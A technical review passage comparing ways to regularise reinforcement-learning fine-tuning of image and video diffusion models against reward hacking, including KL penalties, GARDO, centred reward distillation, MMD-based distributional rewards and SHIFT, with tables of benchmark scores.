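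DDRL's supervised loss used images from Qwen-Image-2, a separate and newer generator, so the policy was partly learning to imitate another model. If Qwen-Image-2 produces better images than unguided Z-Image, the supervised loss could raise the quality scores without preventing reward hacking. In the DDRL paper's own image trial, the base model generated the data. The closest equivalent here would be to compare a supervised loss on Z-Image's own guided images with a KL penalty towards its guided predictions.

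Zheng and colleagues based their own method, conditional contrast regularisation, on guidance. The training program takes the policy's estimate of the finished image, adds noise, and runs the frozen original model on it with and without the prompt. The difference between the two predictions, rescaled to a standard size, gives a direction $\delta$. If $\hat{x}$ is the policy's estimate, the loss is the squared distance from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + \delta$, with the target held fixed when differentiating. The loss never reaches zero because the target always differs from the current estimate by $\delta$. It works more like a second reward for guided-looking images than a restraint on the policy.

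An experiment on a policy trained with the GenEval reward supports the focus on guidance. The researchers found that reinforcement learning had changed the network's predictions roughly at right angles to the guidance direction. They then rotated this change while keeping its size. Rotating it towards guidance made images sharper and closer to their prompts, while rotating it the other way made both worse. Every rotation they tried lowered the reward.

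Their method had the highest DEQA score with all four rewards, and in one case it can be compared with a KL penalty at equal reward. With PickScore, it and the larger penalty both reached a reward of 0.830, and its DEQA score was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the penalty. But its images also scored well above the guided original's 3.92. With HPSv2.1 and the combined reward, they had far more fine contrast, scoring 1,919 and 2,063 on a standard sharpness measure, compared with 1,279 for the guided original. Noise and harsh edges raise that measure, as real detail does, so voters might find those images over-sharpened.

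The baselines also appear to have performed below their potential. GARDO reached only 0.758 on GenEval here, but 0.95 in its developers' own experiments with a different generator. Zheng and colleagues tested three weights for their own method and three for the KL penalty, but they don't report the weight they used for DDRL's supervised loss or any search over it. The new method's advantage also depended on the generator. It was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which the DDRL team used, and where ordinary KL-penalised training moved the policy towards guidance by itself.

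### Slower learning under a KL penalty

GARDO applies DiffusionNFT to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the GenEval reward, and its results show why the stopping point of each run matters. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 are preference models that the policy didn't train on. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
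|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 1.10 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

Much of the KL penalty's apparent protection against hacking after 400 steps came from the policy having learned less. The protection looked complete, since all three preference scores were above the original model's, but the policy had reached only 0.72 on GenEval. After 1,200 steps it had reached 0.90, and its lead over the unpenalised run had shrunk from 0.69 to 0.11 on PickScore and from 0.52 to 0.27 on ImageReward. The lead on HPSv3 shrank proportionally less, from 5.9 to 4.4.

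A fair comparison needs matched reward, since training less is always an easy way to keep images looking good. The comparison at 1,200 steps still slightly favours the penalty, because 0.90 is below 0.94. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, list results for FlowGRPO with and without a KL penalty at the same GenEval score of 0.95. ImageReward was 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without, so the penalty protected image quality at equal reward.

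### Penalties that vary from image to image

GARDO tries to keep that protection without the delay by penalising only images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image $x$, let $W(x)$ be the share of the batch that it beats on a given score. The measure of suspicion is

$$U(x) = W_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + W_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big).$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on an aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward has a suspicion of 0.70. Training initially applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest suspicion. That share then grows by a tenth when average suspicion rises above its recent range and shrinks by a tenth when average suspicion falls below it.

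GARDO also rewards variety. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour among the images for the same prompt, so near-copies of a good image get almost no advantage. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so the policy can't gain by drawing something strange and bad.

In the DiffusionNFT experiment, GARDO had the highest GenEval score and the best results on PickScore and HPSv3. ImageReward is a less independent test, because GARDO uses it to help choose which images to penalise. With GRPO, He and colleagues found a similar trade-off. After 2,000 steps, a policy with an ordinary KL penalty reached 0.81 on GenEval, while GARDO and the unpenalised policy both reached 0.95. At that score, GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3 and the unpenalised policy 6.73. Removing the variety bonus lowered GARDO's HPSv3 score to 8.61, so the selective penalty and the reference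 resets explain only part of the gain. The experiments don't separate the effects of the penalty and the resets.

In a more direct test of a KL penalty's drawbacks, the researchers trained policies on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, and a policy trained with $\beta = 0.04$ succeeded 9% of the time. The rate was 27% or 28% with $\beta = 0.01$ or no penalty, and 38% with GARDO. The stronger penalty evidently held back a useful ability along with any hacks.

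Zhu and colleagues' centred reward distillation adjusts the penalty more simply, by multiplying the KL weight by the image's own reward on a scale from 0 to 1. An image with a text accuracy of 0.2 therefore gets a fifth of the full penalty. This lets the policy move freely away from failures but keeps it close to the anchor on high-scoring images, where hacks are most likely. The method needs no extra reward models, but it applies the same penalty to a genuine success as to a hack with the same score.

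The rest of the method uses DPO's link between rewards and probability ratios. Subtracting the average over a group of images for the same prompt removes the unknown constant. Training then matches the centred log-ratios to the centred rewards, using differences in denoising loss to estimate the log-ratios.

The reference in these ratios follows the policy during training. When it followed too quickly, the policy collapsed to plain lettering on flat backgrounds, the same hack the DDRL team saw. A KL penalty towards the original model limits this drift. Zhu and colleagues use the guided version of that model for the penalty because the unguided one is much weaker. The Z-Image comparison lacked this correction.

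At a text accuracy of 0.92, their method and KL-penalised FlowGRPO had almost the same quality scores, with PickScore values of 22.40 and 22.44, so the main benefit was faster training. The evidence for the varying penalty itself consists of reward curves and sample images, which suggest that it speeds up learning with little loss of quality.

### Comparing whole sets of images

All the preference scores so far rate one image at a time, so a policy that draws almost the same attractive picture for every random seed would do well on them. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges policies by comparing sets of 64 images for each prompt. It measures drift, the distance between the policy's images and the original model's, and diversity, the average difference between the policy's own images.

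They also match rewards strictly, evaluating each training run at the first checkpoint that reaches a chosen reward and counting a setting only if all three of its runs get there. Under this protocol, the KL penalty helped a good deal before it became too strong. They used an efficient method called RAM to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. At a text accuracy of 0.96, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 cut the drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192, but it also doubled the training time. With $\beta = 6$, not all the runs reached 0.96.

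Their own method, distributional functional rewards, aims to go beyond that limit. It keeps RAM's KL-type penalty, which has much the same form as FlowGRPO's, and adds a correction to each image's reward. One version derives the correction from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions based on distances between samples. For an image $x$, the correction is proportional to

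$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\,\|x - x'\|^{b} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\|x - y\|^{b},$$

where $b$ is between 0 and 2. The first term favours images unlike the policy's other images, and the second favours images like the original model's. Suppose the original model draws two kinds of image equally often, a distance of 2 apart, and the policy has come to draw the first kind three times out of four. With $b = 1$, the correction is −0.5 for the common kind and +0.5 for the neglected one. If the policy returns to equal shares, both corrections become zero.

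This version needs only eight images per prompt from the original model, so it is a data-based regulariser, but it acts on the policy's own outputs. The next table compares it with the best KL-only setting that reached each reward. The table also includes a version that uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people, and rewards only differences between the policy's own images.

| Method | Drift, GenEval 0.96 | Diversity, GenEval 0.96 | Drift, text 0.96 | Diversity, text 0.96 |
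|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| KL-type penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD correction | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With DreamSim correction | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 29% in diversity on GenEval comes from the DreamSim version, which never compares the policy's images with the original model's. The MMD version gained 13%. The diversity measure also comes from DreamSim, so some of the 29% may reflect training for nearly the same thing as the test, although Passaro and colleagues measured diversity with a part of DreamSim that they hadn't trained on. Even the best policy's diversity remained well below the original model's 0.302.

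The MMD correction is better suited to preventing collapse than to catching a rare hack. If a policy matches the original model except for a fraction $f$ of junk images, its squared MMD is $f^2$ times that of a policy that draws only junk. At 1% junk, the penalty is a ten-thousandth of its all-junk value, while a forward KL would rise by about 0.01. This is a good reason to keep the KL-type term, which the researchers retained to stabilise training and limit drift. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also combines KL regularisation with off-policy data, using a store of earlier samples to preserve diversity.

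The Z-Image comparison didn't measure diversity, which is a further reason to doubt its results. It used DiffusionNFT for training, and in the tests by Passaro and colleagues, a model trained with that method had a diversity of only 0.109 on GenEval prompts, about a third of the original model's. Any of the five regularisers in the Z-Image comparison could have allowed a similar collapse without lowering its quality scores.

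### Real videos and a motion reward

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward with a supervised loss on real data, as DDRL does, to improve movement in generated video. It starts from the problem that a supervised loss can itself reduce movement. Fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image, on real videos alone cut the share of its videos with substantial movement from 0.67 to 0.33. Yet the Fréchet Video Distance, a common automatic measure of how closely generated videos resemble real ones, improved from 396 to 323, because it responds mostly to the look of individual frames.

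SHIFT's reward comes from networks that learn to distinguish real motion from generated motion. The target is the data distribution tilted by this reward, and the derivation minimises the forward KL from that target to the policy. Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the method substitutes a mixture of real videos and the policy's own videos. The final loss adds two denoising losses. The first is computed on the policy's own videos, each weighted by its advantage, and raises the expected reward. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on real videos. In practice this is again a linear reward with a forward KL to the data, so the supervised loss has the same theoretical weakness against rare hacks as in DDRL.

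The supervised loss did not prevent hacking by itself. With only the short-term motion reward, the motion score rose from 85.9 to 91.0, but the appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6 and the Fréchet distance rose to 503. Ye, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the program drawing separate random noise levels for the two terms, so that the reward could change the video at one level while the supervised loss corrected it at another. Using the same level for both raised the appearance score to 82.5 and cut the distance to 472. The standard version of DDRL already computes both terms at the same denoising steps.

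Updating the reward networks during training helped further, because they could learn to detect new ways the policy was exploiting them. With a second reward for long-term motion added, the appearance score returned to 83.6 and the distance fell to 402, while the motion score was 87.0, about one point above the original model's. Every version in this comparison included the supervised loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much hacking that loss prevented, or whether a KL penalty would have prevented more.
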